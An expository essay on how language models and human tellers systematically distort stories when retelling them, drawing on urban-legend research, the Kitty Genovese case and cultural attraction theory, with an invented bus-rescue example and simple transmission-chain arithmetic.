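# How Language Models Distort Stories When They Retell and Recombine Them

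## Retelling, distortion and the three predictions

A retelling is a new text meant to convey the same events as an earlier text, its source. It may be a summary, a paraphrase or a full story. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a great many retellings, and none of these keeps every detail of its source. Some details change at random, while others change in predictable directions, as folklorists and psychologists have long maintained about the stories people pass on. Their work suggests that a model's retellings might drift in three directions: toward moral tidiness, with clear blame and characters who get what they deserve; toward heroism, with one brave person responsible for the outcome; and toward emotional payoff, with an ending that brings relief, gratitude or a lesson. The same question arises for recombination, the building of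 a new story from parts of two or more sources, though the original is harder to identify in that case.

The most familiar way that language models retell text is by summarizing it. People also increasingly use them to turn recorded facts into media for the public, according to *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026), so one reader may get a few lines of summary about an event that another reads as a complete story. Models also write text for other models. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) describes news reports that one model condenses, a second rewrites and a third reformats for a new audience, while the human reader sees only the last version. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, routinely do something similar. Anthropic's documentation page *Compaction overview* explains how its model Claude replaces the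 older turns of a long conversation with its own summary and continues from there. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, one agent reads a full order history and gives the main agent only the 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that it needs. Anything left out when text is passed on this way is missing from every later step, unless the software has kept the original.

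### An invented example

The following story is invented. A bus stops on a bridge because its engine has failed. The driver sees a teenager in the water, hesitates, and then throws a rope with the help of a passenger whom nobody ever identifies. The teenager survives and never contacts them. An inquiry finds that the driver had skipped the morning engine check.

This story is hard to tell well. The driver's carelessness may be the reason anyone was on the bridge to help, though the inquiry does not find that a check would have caught the fault. Nobody thanks or punishes the driver.

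### How a model retells, and how a person does

Developers first train a model on a vast body of text to predict the next token from the ones before it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes today's models as large conditional probability models, meaning that they predict what is likely to follow a given context. Instruction tuning then uses example requests and good answers to train the model to respond to requests rather than just continue text. Next, in preference training, people or other models compare whole responses, and the training makes the better-rated kind more likely. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that instruction tuning adjusts the model one token at a time, while preference training works on the response as a whole. Preference training also gives the model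 much of its style, including the warmth that users expect. When somebody pastes in the bus story and asks for a retelling, the model writes it token by token, and each choice depends on the request, the source and the words already written.

A person who retells the bus story a week later usually has no text to consult and largely reconstructs it. *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* describes how adults' expectations about how stories go, which psychologists call schemas, shape both what they take in and what they recall. Tellers add causal links that seem to be missing and drop details that don't fit.

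A human teller who leaves out the driver's hesitation may have forgotten it. A model with the source in its context still has access to that detail, so if it omits the hesitation, the cause lies in how it selects and words its material. This advantage lasts only while the source remains in context. A model given only someone else's summary is no better placed than a person who heard the story second-hand.

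### Random error and systematic distortion

A systematic distortion is a change that occurs more often in one direction than in the opposite one. Suppose a model retells the bus story a hundred times from the same source. The retellings will differ because models normally pick each token partly by chance. If this variation is random, the hesitation will be a little longer in some retellings and a little shorter in about as many others. But if the hesitation vanishes in sixty retellings and grows in two, the distortion is systematic.

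The distinction between random and systematic error comes from the science of measurement. JCGM, the international committee that maintains its vocabulary, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, with an average generally assumed to be zero. Random error equals the total error minus the systematic error. Psychologists draw a similar line in human memory. *Defending the narrative self* describes Schacter and Addis's view that many alterations of a remembered experience are not random errors, because the mind interprets and updates the event as it reconstructs it, in ways that serve present needs.

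We can predict the direction of only the systematic part of the distortion. For random errors, we can estimate how widely they will scatter, but not the direction of the next one. A single retelling is weak evidence of systematic distortion, because the loss of any one hesitation could be chance.

The two kinds of error also behave differently when retellings are themselves retold. Researchers study this with a transmission chain, an experiment in which each participant or model retells the version produced by the one before, starting from a seed text. Imagine a score from 0 to 6 for how heroic the driver appears, and let each retelling shift that score by a constant bias *b* plus a random error with standard deviation *σ*. After *n* retellings the expected shift is *n* × *b*. The random errors partly cancel, so if they are independent their spread grows only to *σ* × √*n*. Take a bias of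 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After one retelling the noise is five times the size of the drift, and a reader would see nothing but noise. After 25 retellings both stand at 2.5, and from then on the drift is the larger. (There is another way to make it visible. The average of 100 separate first retellings has a noise of only 0.05, half the bias.)

This arithmetic is too simple for real stories in at least two ways. First, drift must eventually slow down, because scores have ceilings and a hesitation can be removed only once. The versions that retellings tend to settle on are called attractors. Second, losses behave differently from shifts. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) gives a schematic example in which a teller passes on the components ABCDEF and a listener retains only A, D and E. When that listener retells the story, the next audience can get B back only if somebody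 invents it.

The changes may reinforce themselves as well as add up. Ghafouri and Ferrara treat a chain of models as one random operation applied repeatedly under a fixed instruction, with the current text as its only memory. They argue that as the text becomes more structured, the next step becomes more likely to produce something structured in the same way. There is a similar idea in the theory of human chains. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), repeated transmission can amplify individual learners' biases until the end of a chain is informative about the biases of the people in it. One such bias is content bias, a tendency to notice, remember or pass on one kind of content more than another.

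### When a change counts as a distortion

Some differences from the source are acceptable. A faithful retelling leaves its reader with the same beliefs about the events as the source would, and a good summary can do that in a fifth of the words. Some tasks also require changes. Park and colleagues call a departure warranted when the narrator assigned to the model accounts for it. By their criterion, a victim who narrates may leave out what the victim could not have known, but no narrator justifies deleting the agent of a harmful act. In the bus story, omitting the engine check looks warranted if the teenager narrates, because the teenager did not know about it that day, but the same omission misleads if the narrator is a neutral reporter.

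The most consequential changes are accountability distortions, which alter who did what to whom or what caused what. Park and colleagues distinguish several forms. A retelling can leave out the actor, as when "the driver skipped the engine check" becomes "the morning check never happened", which is in the active voice but mentions no person. It can drop a causal link, so that a bus that stopped because its engine failed is now standing on the bridge with a dead engine. It can also swap perpetrator and victim, as when the driver becomes the victim of a negligent bus company. None of the three requires an outright false sentence.

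A systematic change can fall outside all three predictions. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines rewrites that turn a hedged claim into a firm one, and holds that a rewrite should preserve the source's certainty as well as its content. A retelling in which the skipped check "caused" the breakdown would break that rule, because the inquiry found only that the driver skipped the check.

### Scoring the three predictions

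Each prediction needs a definition that two independent coders could apply to the same text with mostly the same results. The scales below run from 0 to 2 for each part, with 1 for cases in between. A coder scores the source and the retelling separately, and the distortion is the difference between the two scores.

Moral tidiness means that blame is clear, motives are unmixed and people get what they deserve. Each of these earns 2 points if the text settles it completely and 0 if the text leaves it open. The bus story scores low because the driver did wrong in the morning and right on the bridge, and neither act has consequences. Role labels can help with the scoring. *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (2025) sorts characters into 22 roles, grouped as protagonist, antagonist or innocent, and allows a character's role to change between passages. In the source, the driver is a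 protagonist on the bridge and an antagonist in the inquiry's findings, while a tidier version keeps only one of these roles.

A retelling can remove the mismatch between conduct and outcome in opposite ways. One retelling punishes the wrongdoer by having the bus company dismiss the driver, who accepts that this is fair. Another removes the wrong, so that the engine simply fails and there is nothing to punish. A coder who measured only how much blame falls on the driver could miss both changes. If five retellings add a dismissal and five delete the engine check, the average blame may not change, although all ten are tidier than the source. The score should instead measure how much mismatch remains, with a separate note of how the retelling removed it.

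Psychology gives a reason to expect more than one kind of repair to an unfair story. According to just-world theory, as summarised in *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* (Conway, Dawtry and colleagues, 2024), people want to believe that everyone gets what they deserve. Innocent suffering threatens this belief, and people may respond by trying to put things right or, where that is impossible or too demanding, by reinterpreting events until they seem fair. *Getting “Just Deserts” or Seeing the “Silver Lining”* (Harvey and Callan, 2014) treats two such reinterpretations as substitutes. Observers can see a misfortune as the result of an earlier misdeed or expect the victim's later life to make up for it, and those who do one have less need to do the other. A coder who looks for only one kind of repair will likewise miss the others, although these two reinterpretations are not the same as punishing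 and erasing.

A retelling shifts toward heroism when it credits the outcome to one deliberate, brave agent instead of to luck, hesitation or several people. *Nostalgia and Heroism* defines a heroic act as researchers usually do, as extreme prosocial behaviour that is voluntary, carries significant risk, requires sacrifice and comes without expectation of personal gain. Some scholars object that heroism is in the eye of the beholder. A coder can avoid this dispute by scoring only what the text presents: how far it credits the result to one person, how promptly and deliberately that person acts, and how much the person risks or gives up. The driver who throws a rope from a bridge takes little risk, so a retelling that sends the driver into the water scores higher.

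A retelling can also distort a story by changing its emphasis. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025) separates who is cast as hero, villain or victim from which of them the text dwells on, so two texts with the same hero and villain can still deliver very different messages. For example, a retelling could keep every fact about the driver but spend nine sentences in ten on the rope.

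Emotional payoff means an ending that resolves the tension with relief, reconciliation, gratitude or a lesson. Existing scales for life stories come close to what a coder needs. *Narrative Identity* (McAdams and McLean, 2013) lists several, including redemption (a clearly bad event leads to a clearly good outcome), coherent positive resolution (the tensions close and the ending is positive) and meaning making (from no meaning, through a concrete lesson, to a deep insight about life). These three convert easily to scores of 0, 1 and 2. The bus story starts above zero because the teenager survives, but it has no reconciliation, gratitude or lesson.

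Applied to the bus story, the three predictions give these changes:

| Detail in the source | Toward moral tidiness | Toward heroism | Toward emotional payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bus stops because its engine has failed | The skipped check becomes the proven cause, or the failure becomes plain bad luck | The driver brakes on seeing the teenager | The breakdown turns out to be providential |
| The driver hesitates | Hesitation becomes pure caution or pure cowardice | The hesitation disappears | The driver conquers a fear, and the text says so |
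| The driver throws a rope | No particular change | The driver climbs down or dives in | The rescue ends in an embrace |
| An unidentified passenger helps | No particular change | The passenger disappears or follows orders | The passenger gets a name and a farewell |
| The teenager never makes contact | The driver receives the thanks a rescuer deserves | No particular change | The teenager writes a letter or visits |
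| The inquiry finds that the driver skipped the check | The driver loses the job, or the finding disappears | The finding disappears | The driver learns from it and never skips a check again |

Some of these changes fit two predictions at once. Deleting the inquiry's finding makes the story both tidier and more heroic, so that deletion alone doesn't show which tendency caused it. A dismissal is more informative because it makes the story tidier but less flattering to the hero. A thirty-word summary has to omit most of the details, so a missing hesitation is evidence of a drift toward heroism only if hesitations are omitted more often than equally minor details with no moral significance, such as the fact that the check was due in the morning. The predictions would fail if retellings dwelt on the hesitation, or gave the passenger the larger part in the rescue, as often as they did the reverse.

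## What rumour and legend research found in stories people pass on

The oldest evidence about retelling comes from stories that folklorists and psychologists wrote down while people were still passing them around. These stories have often gone through far more tellers than a laboratory study could include, but the first version has usually disappeared.

### Legends and their variants

The contemporary legend, often called an urban legend, is the kind of story closest to a news report. Fine and Turner (2000), in *Contemporary Legends and Claims of Corporate Malfeasance*, define it as a traditional story about modern life that people tell as true without solid evidence. The teller typically credits it to a friend of a friend, a witness who seems trustworthy but is too distant to question. Some legends are true. Fine traced 45 cases of mice in Coca-Cola bottles that reached American appeals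 courts between 1914 and 1976.

In the legend of the Kentucky Fried Rat, a woman eats takeaway chicken in a dark car, notices something odd about one piece, turns on the light and finds she has bitten into a rat. In most versions the restaurant is merely careless, but in some the employees fried the rat for a dare. The customer may need her stomach pumped, and in a few versions she goes mad. Many tellers end the story with the company paying her a generous settlement.

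Folklorists have no seed text to set beside the retellings, so they compare the variants with one another. Walter Anderson, replying to a critic in *Zu Albert Wesselski's Angriffen auf die finnische folkloristische Forschungsmethode* (1935), required researchers to gather every recorded version in any language, compare them feature by feature, and track where and when each was recorded. He applied this method to a folktale he called "The Tsar's Dog", in which a wife turns her husband into a dog, the dog saves a tsar's baby from a kidnapping wizard, and the husband finally turns the wife and her lover into horses. Anderson tabulated 11 features across 45 versions. The husband becomes a dog in all 45, but he later turns into a sparrow, a raven, a hoopoe or a duck, depending on the teller.

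### Regularities in what tellers keep and change

In 1909 the Danish folklorist Axel Olrik proposed a set of "epic laws" for folk narrative. Only two characters act in a scene at once, and they tend to be opposites. Events come in threes, and the plot follows a single strand and centres on one leading character. The story continues past its climax until things are calm again. If the bus story followed these laws, the unidentified passenger would gradually disappear, and somebody would add a quiet scene after the rescue. Olrik based his laws on finished tales, so they describe the shape of stories that had already lasted, and he didn't measure how any story changed.

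In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman tried to describe how stories change. They distinguished levelling, in which details drop out; sharpening, in which the few remaining details become more prominent; and assimilation, in which tellers alter the story to fit their own expectations and interests. They demonstrated all three in laboratory chains of retelling and used them to interpret rumours from the Second World War. The first two terms are easy to apply afterwards to almost any story, because any missing detail can be called levelled and any surviving one sharpened. Assimilation is more informative about the direction in which a story changes, provided we know what the tellers expected.

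*Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001) quotes Allport and Postman's report that nearly identical rumours circulated on both sides of the 1943 Detroit race riots. In one, white sailors had thrown a Black baby off a bridge, and in the other, Black attackers had thrown a white baby off it. Another account from the riots describes how a rumour grew in the white districts. At first the rumour was that someone had raped a white woman on the bridge, then that the attacker had also killed her, and later that he had thrown her baby into the river as well. Each addition made the attacker more hateful, and none introduced a rescuer.

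People also tend to attach a story to the largest or best-known company in its market, even if the story began with a smaller one. Fine called this the Goliath effect in 1985. It would explain why the rat comes from Kentucky Fried Chicken and why another legend puts worms in McDonald's hamburgers. But which company seems the natural culprit depends on who is telling the story. When Turner asked people whether they had heard anything peculiar about a fried-chicken chain, white informants usually told her about the rat. Some Black informants instead told her that the Ku Klux Klan owned Church's, a smaller chain, and was adding an ingredient to sterilize Black men.

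Tellers also reuse parts of legends, which folklorists call motifs. Fine and Turner heard that Colonel Sanders had stolen his chicken recipe from a Black domestic worker, and they heard the same about the founders of Church's and Popeyes. Another motif is the televised confession. In one rumour, the head of Procter & Gamble admits to Satanism on *Donahue*; in another, the makers of a crown-shaped air freshener thank their Black customers on *The Jerry Springer Show* while secretly associating with the Klan. When telling a rumour about the fashion company Liz Claiborne, white informants usually named *Donahue* as the programme and Black informants *Oprah*. This recombination leaves the plot intact while changing the details that make it believable to a particular audience.

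### Do folktales correct themselves?

Anderson thought that folktales were remarkably stable despite this variation. He asked his students to imagine an original with seven features, A to G. One recorded version lacks A and G, another has lost everything after C, and a third has garbled D. None matches the original, but a dozen such versions are usually enough to reconstruct it, because their errors fall in different places. He compared them to shots scattered around a bull's-eye that none has hit. In effect, he was claiming that retelling produces plenty of random error but very little systematic distortion.

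Anderson explained the stability with what he called the law of self-correction. A teller has usually heard the tale several times from the same person, which corrects lapses of memory and liberties taken in a single telling. The teller has usually also heard it from several people, which corrects errors peculiar to any one of them. Anderson specified that this applied to tellers, not listeners. Many people hear a long tale only once, but very few of them dare to tell it.

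Anderson was replying to Albert Wesselski, who disputed both the stability of the tales and Anderson's explanation for it. Wesselski found that only three of 19 German versions of "The Two Travellers" were even roughly alike. He considered it unproven that tellers normally hear several versions, and pointed out that printed collections such as the Grimms' had sold in the millions and could have kept the tales steady. Anderson answered that "The Tsar's Dog" had spread entirely by word of mouth. He also listed villages with many known storytellers, including eight in one Spanish village and ten in and around a Russian one. The list shows that a teller could have heard several versions, but it doesn't show that many tellers did.

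In all three similar versions of "The Two Travellers", a shoemaker is involved in a tailor's loss of his eyes and is punished for it, but the punishment varies. Crows scratch out the shoemaker's eyes in one version, wild animals tear him apart in another, and the lord of a castle sends him away in the third.

That pattern bears on a weakness in Anderson's method. Comparing versions removes only the errors that tellers do not share. If most tellers punish a villain whom the first teller let go, the reconstructed original will contain the punishment too. Critics in Anderson's day objected that the reconstructed originals were more logical and better made than any version on record, and suspected that this polish had come from long retelling. Anderson replied that anyone who compares real variants can see a well-built original behind them, and that the centre around which they vary normally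 stays the same for centuries. Without early written versions, though, nobody can tell whether that centre matches the original. Seljamaa objects more broadly that the law treats folktales as autonomous entities governed by their own laws, even though people are the ones who change them and may have reasons to do so.

Anderson himself accepted that a story's standard form sometimes changes. In "The Emperor and the Abbot" a ruler sets an abbot three riddles, and a humbler man in disguise answers them. The riddles are easy to swap, and Anderson worked out that a teller who knew two sets of three could combine, drop or keep them in 34 ways. In this case, hearing several versions produces new mixtures instead of restoring the old set. He also found that the standard form had changed around 1300, 1500 and 1700, mostly for the better. Around 1500 the riddle "What am I thinking?" replaced "How far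 is it from fortune to misfortune?" The answer to the newer riddle is that the ruler thinks he is talking to the abbot, which reveals the disguise and gives the story a much better ending.

A transmission chain in which each person or model sees only the version before it lacks both of Anderson's safeguards.

### Counting what popular legends contain

Heath and colleagues tested whether legends succeed because they inform people or because they stir emotions, using disgust as the test case. Sixty-three students rated 76 legends with disgusting content and 36 others, and said how willing they would be to pass them on. At least eight students rated each story. With the other ratings held constant, willingness rose with interest (a coefficient of 0.49), plausibility (0.34), disgust (0.27) and surprise (0.24). Neither a moral lesson nor practical information made a significant difference. The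 effect of disgust did not appear in an analysis that considered emotions alone, so it is less robust than that of interest.

Their second study compared mild, middle and strong versions of the same legends. In one legend, a man finds a dead rat in his soft drink. He smells it and drinks nothing in the mild version, drinks the liquid in the middle version, and swallows pieces of the rat in the strong version. Forty-two students each read 12 legends at one of the three strengths and rated their willingness to pass them on using a seven-point scale. They rated the strong versions 0.71 points higher than the mild ones, even though they found the strong versions the least plausible. The strong version scored higher than the mild one in 10 of the 12 legends. The middle versions did no better than the mild ones.

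Since people may not do what they say they would, the third study looked at the ten leading websites that collected urban legends. The researchers counted seven types of disgusting motif in the 76 legends, and each additional motif raised by about 20% the chance that one more site listed the legend. Every legend in the sample had at least one such motif, so the result doesn't show that disgusting legends spread more widely than other kinds. It also doesn't show that anybody made a story more disgusting while retelling it, because people may have just dropped the milder ones. The theory of convergence covers this difference between selection and transformation. In a laboratory chain, *Chicken tumours and a fishy revenge* found that people recalled highly emotional legends better, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant, so the effect of disgust is probably one example of a wider effect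 of emotion.

Danger is another feature of popular legends. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, argue that ignoring a true warning usually does more harm than heeding a false one, so people can be expected to believe claims about hazards more readily than claims about benefits. They wrote pairs of statements that presented the same fact either as a risk or as an advantage. When 202 American volunteers rated how true each statement seemed on a seven-point scale, the risks averaged 4.74 and the advantages 4.34. The gap was about the same in a second group of 977.

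Fessler and colleagues collected 220 urban legends from six websites, picking those that a site listed as most popular or that appeared on at least two sites. They left out legends about political candidates because campaigns spread negative stories on purpose. Seven coders who did not know the hypothesis judged separately whether each legend described a hazard and whether it described a benefit, giving 1,540 judgements on each question. They found a hazard 1,198 times and a benefit 375 times, a ratio of about three to one. Among 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the ratio was only about 1.5 to one.

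A legend that contains a hazard can still end well. For example, the coders could have marked the fried rat as a hazard and the settlement as a benefit. The count is therefore much better evidence of what popular legends are about than of how they end.

### How the Genovese murder became a parable

We do have a record of the original events behind one famous story. Winston Moseley murdered Kitty Genovese in the Kew Gardens district of New York early on 13 March 1964. Two weeks later the *New York Times* reported on its front page that 38 respectable citizens had watched for more than half an hour and that nobody had called the police during the attack. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) compared this account with the trial transcripts, other legal documents and the research of a local historian, Joseph De May.

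| The familiar story | The evidence |
|---|---|
| Thirty-eight neighbours watched. | Five neighbours testified, and three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together. A prosecutor remembered finding about half a dozen usable eyewitnesses. Nobody has ever produced a list of 38. |
| They watched three attacks over half an hour. | There were two attacks. The eyewitnesses had brief glimpses of the first, and the second took place in a stairwell that only one known witness could see. |
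| They knew that they were watching a murder. | None of the trial witnesses reported seeing the stabbing. One saw two people standing close together and went back to bed. |
| Nobody intervened. | A neighbour shouted and Moseley ran off, after which Genovese got up and walked out of sight. Another neighbour later rushed to her side. |
| Nobody called the police until she was dead. | Residents later claimed that people had called after the first attack. Genovese was still alive when the police arrived. |

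Almost all the changes make the neighbours look worse. Confused glimpses become half an hour of deliberate watching, which gives the neighbours a clear and shameful motive. The retellings omit the people who helped or play down their importance. The *Times* article and some textbooks do mention the shout that drove Moseley off, but as part of a story about inaction, so a reader can learn that somebody shouted and still believe that nobody did anything.

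Manning and colleagues call the result a parable, the opposite of the Good Samaritan. Its lesson has changed over time. The newspaper blamed apathy. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, whose experiments on bystanders began with this case, wanted to defend the neighbours against that charge and blamed the inhibiting effect of other people's presence. The evidence from those experiments doesn't depend on whether the story is accurate. But Manning and colleagues say the story discouraged psychologists from asking when groups make helping more likely.

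Most of this distortion was in place within two weeks, in a single newspaper article that later writers copied, rather than building up slowly over many retellings. Manning and colleagues checked ten popular psychology textbooks and found the story in all of them, always with the claim that nobody intervened or called the police before Genovese died. One describes the neighbours standing "at their windows in fascination". Textbook authors often work from secondary sources and like to keep a story simple for students, so a vivid early version can last for decades without changing further.

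A version of this parable in which the neighbours were blameless would also be inaccurate. The prosecutor believed that many people had heard the screams, possibly more than 38. He kept two witnesses out of court because their "horrible conduct" might have distracted the jury. The claims about early calls to the police are mostly recollections from decades later. An accurate account has to leave some of the blame unsettled, which makes it harder to teach.

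### The three predictions against this record

The evidence supports moral tidiness fairly well if we consider its parts separately. Blame becomes clearer and motives become simpler in the Genovese story and the Detroit rumours. People get what they deserve in many folktales, where tellers change the form of the punishment but still include one. The same is true of some legends, and Fine and Turner note that a settlement in the fried-rat story implies that justice was done. But the Klan's supposed ally boasts on television and keeps the profits, and Genovese's neighbours go unpunished. These two stories would score 2 for clear blame and 0 for just deserts.

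The evidence is weakest for heroism. Olrik's leading character need not be brave, and the leading character of a contemporary legend is often a random victim, such as a customer who buys a bucket of chicken. Retellings of the Genovese case became less heroic because they left out people who had helped. "The Tsar's Dog" has something like a hero, but listeners know that it is fiction. Genre may matter a good deal, because people tell legends as warnings about the real world, and a capable rescuer would make a warning less alarming.

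The research also only partly supports the idea that stories people pass on have an emotional payoff. Popular legends produce strong feelings, but disgust, fear and anger are far more prominent than relief or gratitude. Heath and colleagues mention some hopeful stories that circulated, including a chain letter promising $1,000 from Bill Gates and wartime rumours that peace was close. They also cite an earlier experiment by Heath in which people passed on exaggeratedly good news about pleasant subjects and exaggeratedly bad news about unpleasant ones. Retelling may therefore intensify whatever feeling a subject already has. The Genovese story acquired a lesson at its end, but in the ratings of 112 legends, a moral lesson did not make people more likely to pass a story on.

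### The stories that nobody collected

Apart from the experiments, all of this evidence comes from stories that lasted long enough for somebody to write them down. Little and Dunstone (2025), in *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, point out that in oral traditions we can't know what a story originally looked like, how it changed or which other stories died out.

The three-to-one ratio of hazards to benefits could have arisen in different ways. If people start 300 legends about hazards and 100 about benefits, and pass on both kinds equally well so that a quarter of each survive, a collector will find 75 and 25. The collector will find the same numbers if people start 200 of each but strongly favour hazards when passing them on, so that 75 hazard legends survive and only 25 of the others. The collector also could not tell from these numbers whether any of the 75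 began as stories about benefits and became warnings as people retold them.

Collectors also select stories according to their own preferences. The websites in both studies existed largely to list and debunk well-known legends, so a dull or accurate story had little chance of being included. A faithful retelling of an ordinary event would not have looked like a legend, so these collections provide almost no evidence of how often people retell things correctly.

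## Why repeated retelling can converge on the same version

Collections of legends don't show whether people passed on some versions more than others or rewrote them. The anthropologist Dan Sperber based a theory of culture on the idea that people change what they hear when they retell it.

### Transmission as transformation

Sperber (1996), in *Author’s presentation of Explaining Culture*, describes culture as long causal chains in which thoughts and public acts alternate. Somebody tells a story to a listener, who forms a memory of it and later builds a new telling from that memory. Sperber thinks each step normally transforms the content, and that an exact copy is the limiting case of zero transformation. He rejects the view, familiar from Richard Dawkins's idea of "memes", that such chains consist of copying with occasional errors.

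Sperber argues that a story can stay recognisable after a hundred retellings, even if each one changes it, because the changes tend in particular directions. If every possible version is a point on a map, each retelling is a move from one point to another. Near some points, called attractors, the moves are small and tend to cancel out, so the versions stay close together, "mimicking replication". Some attractors are the same in all cultures and periods, while others belong to one culture and may not last.

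*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word and a student who, without thinking about it, writes it correctly in their notes. If students only copied, the mistake would pass into their notes and then to anyone who borrowed them. The correct spelling survives because the student does not copy exactly. Claidière and colleagues call the processes that keep content preservative and those that rebuild it constructive, and they think nearly all human transmission involves both.

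A listener who expects rescuers to act promptly may similarly "correct" the bus driver's hesitation. Unlike the student's correction, which restores what the lecturer meant, this one removes something that happened. An attractor can therefore keep a story stable even when the stable version is inaccurate.

This limits how well Anderson's self-correction can work. In a village where everybody expects rescuers to be prompt, hearing the bus story from five neighbours would not bring the hesitation back.

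### Attraction and selection

Selection among faithful copies can produce the same proportions as attraction. Suppose there are 100 tellings of the bus story, half with the hesitation and half in a bold version without it. If everybody repeats the story accurately, but people tell the bold version to three listeners each and the hesitant version to one, the next round has 150 bold tellings and 50 hesitant ones, so 75% are bold. If instead everybody tells one listener, and half of those who heard about the hesitation leave it out, the next round has 75 bold tellings and 25 hesitant ones, so 75% are again bold.

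Selection and transformation give different results if all 100 tellings start with the hesitation. Selection leaves the hesitation in every telling because there is no bold version to favour, while transformation produces 50 bold tellings in the first round. A transmission chain is a good test of transformation because nobody in it can choose between rival versions either. Any drift must come from changes the retellers make, including their choice of which details to keep.

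Outside the laboratory, both processes usually operate together, and the result can be hard to predict from either one alone. *What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell, 2017) discusses a model by Claidière and Sperber in which people smoke between zero and 30 cigarettes a day. Each newcomer picks an older smoker to learn from, then tends to shift toward either five or 25 a day. If newcomers pick at random, the population clusters around five and 25. If they strongly prefer to learn from people who smoke ten a day, it clusters around ten, even though individuals still tend to shift toward five or 25.

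Buskell uses this model to show that writers have meant four different things by "attractor". It can be the pattern in how individuals change what they learn, the point where versions cluster, a version that is becoming more common, or the balance at which a population settles. All four may coincide when transformation is the only process affecting the versions, but they may differ when someone also selects among them, for example by asking a language model for ten retellings and publishing the most moving one.

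### The dispute with Boyd, Richerson and Henrich

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich developed a rival approach that borrows its mathematics from population genetics. Their models mostly assume that people learn by copying fairly accurately, and that biases affect which variants they learn or retain. A content bias in this sense affects which version of a story people learn or retain, but doesn't rewrite the story.

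Boyd and Richerson do allow for rewriting, which they call guided variation: someone learns something from another person and then modifies it. Mesoudi, who works in the same tradition, thinks this resembles attraction. Buskell disagrees, because in guided variation the learner first copies accurately and changes the copy later, perhaps over years, whereas Sperber and his followers hold that people transform the content while they are learning it. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, adds that people pass on culture largely through activities such as argument and conversation, whose purpose may not be to reproduce anything faithfully.

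The two sides also explain stability differently. *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, 2018) says that other theorists treat biased transformation as a source of change and use accurate copying to explain why culture stays stable. In attraction theory, biased transformation both moves a story toward an attractor and keeps it there, as the students' corrections keep the spelling the same.

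Part of the disagreement is over what "attraction" means. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, point out that Claidière and colleagues define it so broadly that it covers every instance of cultural change. Claidière and colleagues accept this and call selection a special case of attraction. But if attraction includes selection, we can't tell from finding it in a set of stories whether anybody rewrote them. The narrower sense, in which attraction means biased transformation, is more useful for studying retellings. Buskell reports that most researchers on both sides now agree that people both copy and transform, so the open question is how much of each they do with a given kind of story.

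### Do attractors explain anything?

Critics have called the theory circular. They argue that it explains why rescue stories so often end with gratitude by calling gratitude an attractor, then uses those same endings as evidence that gratitude is an attractor.

In a passage that Buskell quotes, Sperber wrote that an attractor is an abstract statistical construct that "does not physically 'attract' anything", and that identifying one is not a causal explanation. Scott-Phillips and colleagues compare attractors to life expectancy, which summarises many deaths but doesn't cause them. A causal explanation has to come from what they call factors of attraction, which may be psychological, such as a habit of attention, or ecological, such as which ingredients a cook can buy locally.

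Their best example is portraits. Psychologists already knew that people notice a face more readily when its eyes look straight at them. This suggests that portraits should gradually shift toward a direct gaze wherever custom stops dictating where sitters look. Morin found such a shift in Renaissance Europe and in Korea under the Joseon dynasty. The evidence for the preference came from outside the portraits and the prediction could have failed, so the argument isn't circular.

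Buskell's main complaint, in *Looking for Middle Ground in Cultural Attraction Theory*, is that the theory itself contributes little to the testable claims made by researchers it inspired. The causes it allows range from memory to the rotation of the Earth, and it gives researchers little help in deciding which matter in a given case. He calls its account of causes "exceedingly loose". He thinks studies like the one on portraits get their predictions from an assumption about innate features of the human mind. *Cultural Attractor Theory and Explanation*, his earlier paper (2017), proposed a remedy, which was to recast the theory as one of forces so that it could explain why versions have the distribution they do.

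Heintz, Blancke and Scott-Phillips (2019), in *Methods for studying cultural attraction*, concede that attraction theory is only a framework and makes no specific predictions by itself, but they argue that each study within it can be wrong about its psychological assumption, its description of the cultural pattern, or the causal link between the two. They also advise researchers to study how transmission works instead of treating it as a black box.

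This reply defends the individual studies better than it defends the general theory. Buskell's demand also applies to claims about language models. Saying that a model dropped the hesitation because retellings drift toward heroism only restates the observation. The explanation that preference training rewarded decisive heroes is testable, because it implies that the same model would keep the hesitation more often before that training. Still, a pattern can be useful before anyone has explained it. If chains from many different seeds have ended near one version, we can reasonably guess where the next chain will go.

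### A worked example with two versions

The bus driver's hesitation shows how such a pattern can arise. Suppose that in every version of the story, the driver either hesitates or acts at once. Each retelling changes "hesitated" to "acted at once" with probability 0.30 and makes the reverse change with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented.

Let *p* be the share of chains whose current version has the driver acting at once. After the next retelling, 95% of those chains keep that version and 30% of the others switch to it, so the new share is 0.95*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*), or 0.30 + 0.65*p*. If every chain starts from "hesitated", *p* rises from 0 to 30% after one retelling, 49.5% after two, 62% after three and 85% after ten.

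The share *p* of chains with "acted at once" stops changing when equal numbers of chains switch in each direction, which means that 0.30(1 − *p*) = 0.05*p*, so *p* = 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. For example, suppose 600 of 700 chains have "acted at once". In the next round, 5% of the 600 switch to "hesitated" and 30% of the other 100 switch back. Both groups contain 30 chains, so the total stays the same although individual chains continue to change. On average, a chain keeps "acted at once" for 20 retellings before switching to "hesitated", which it keeps for a little over three.

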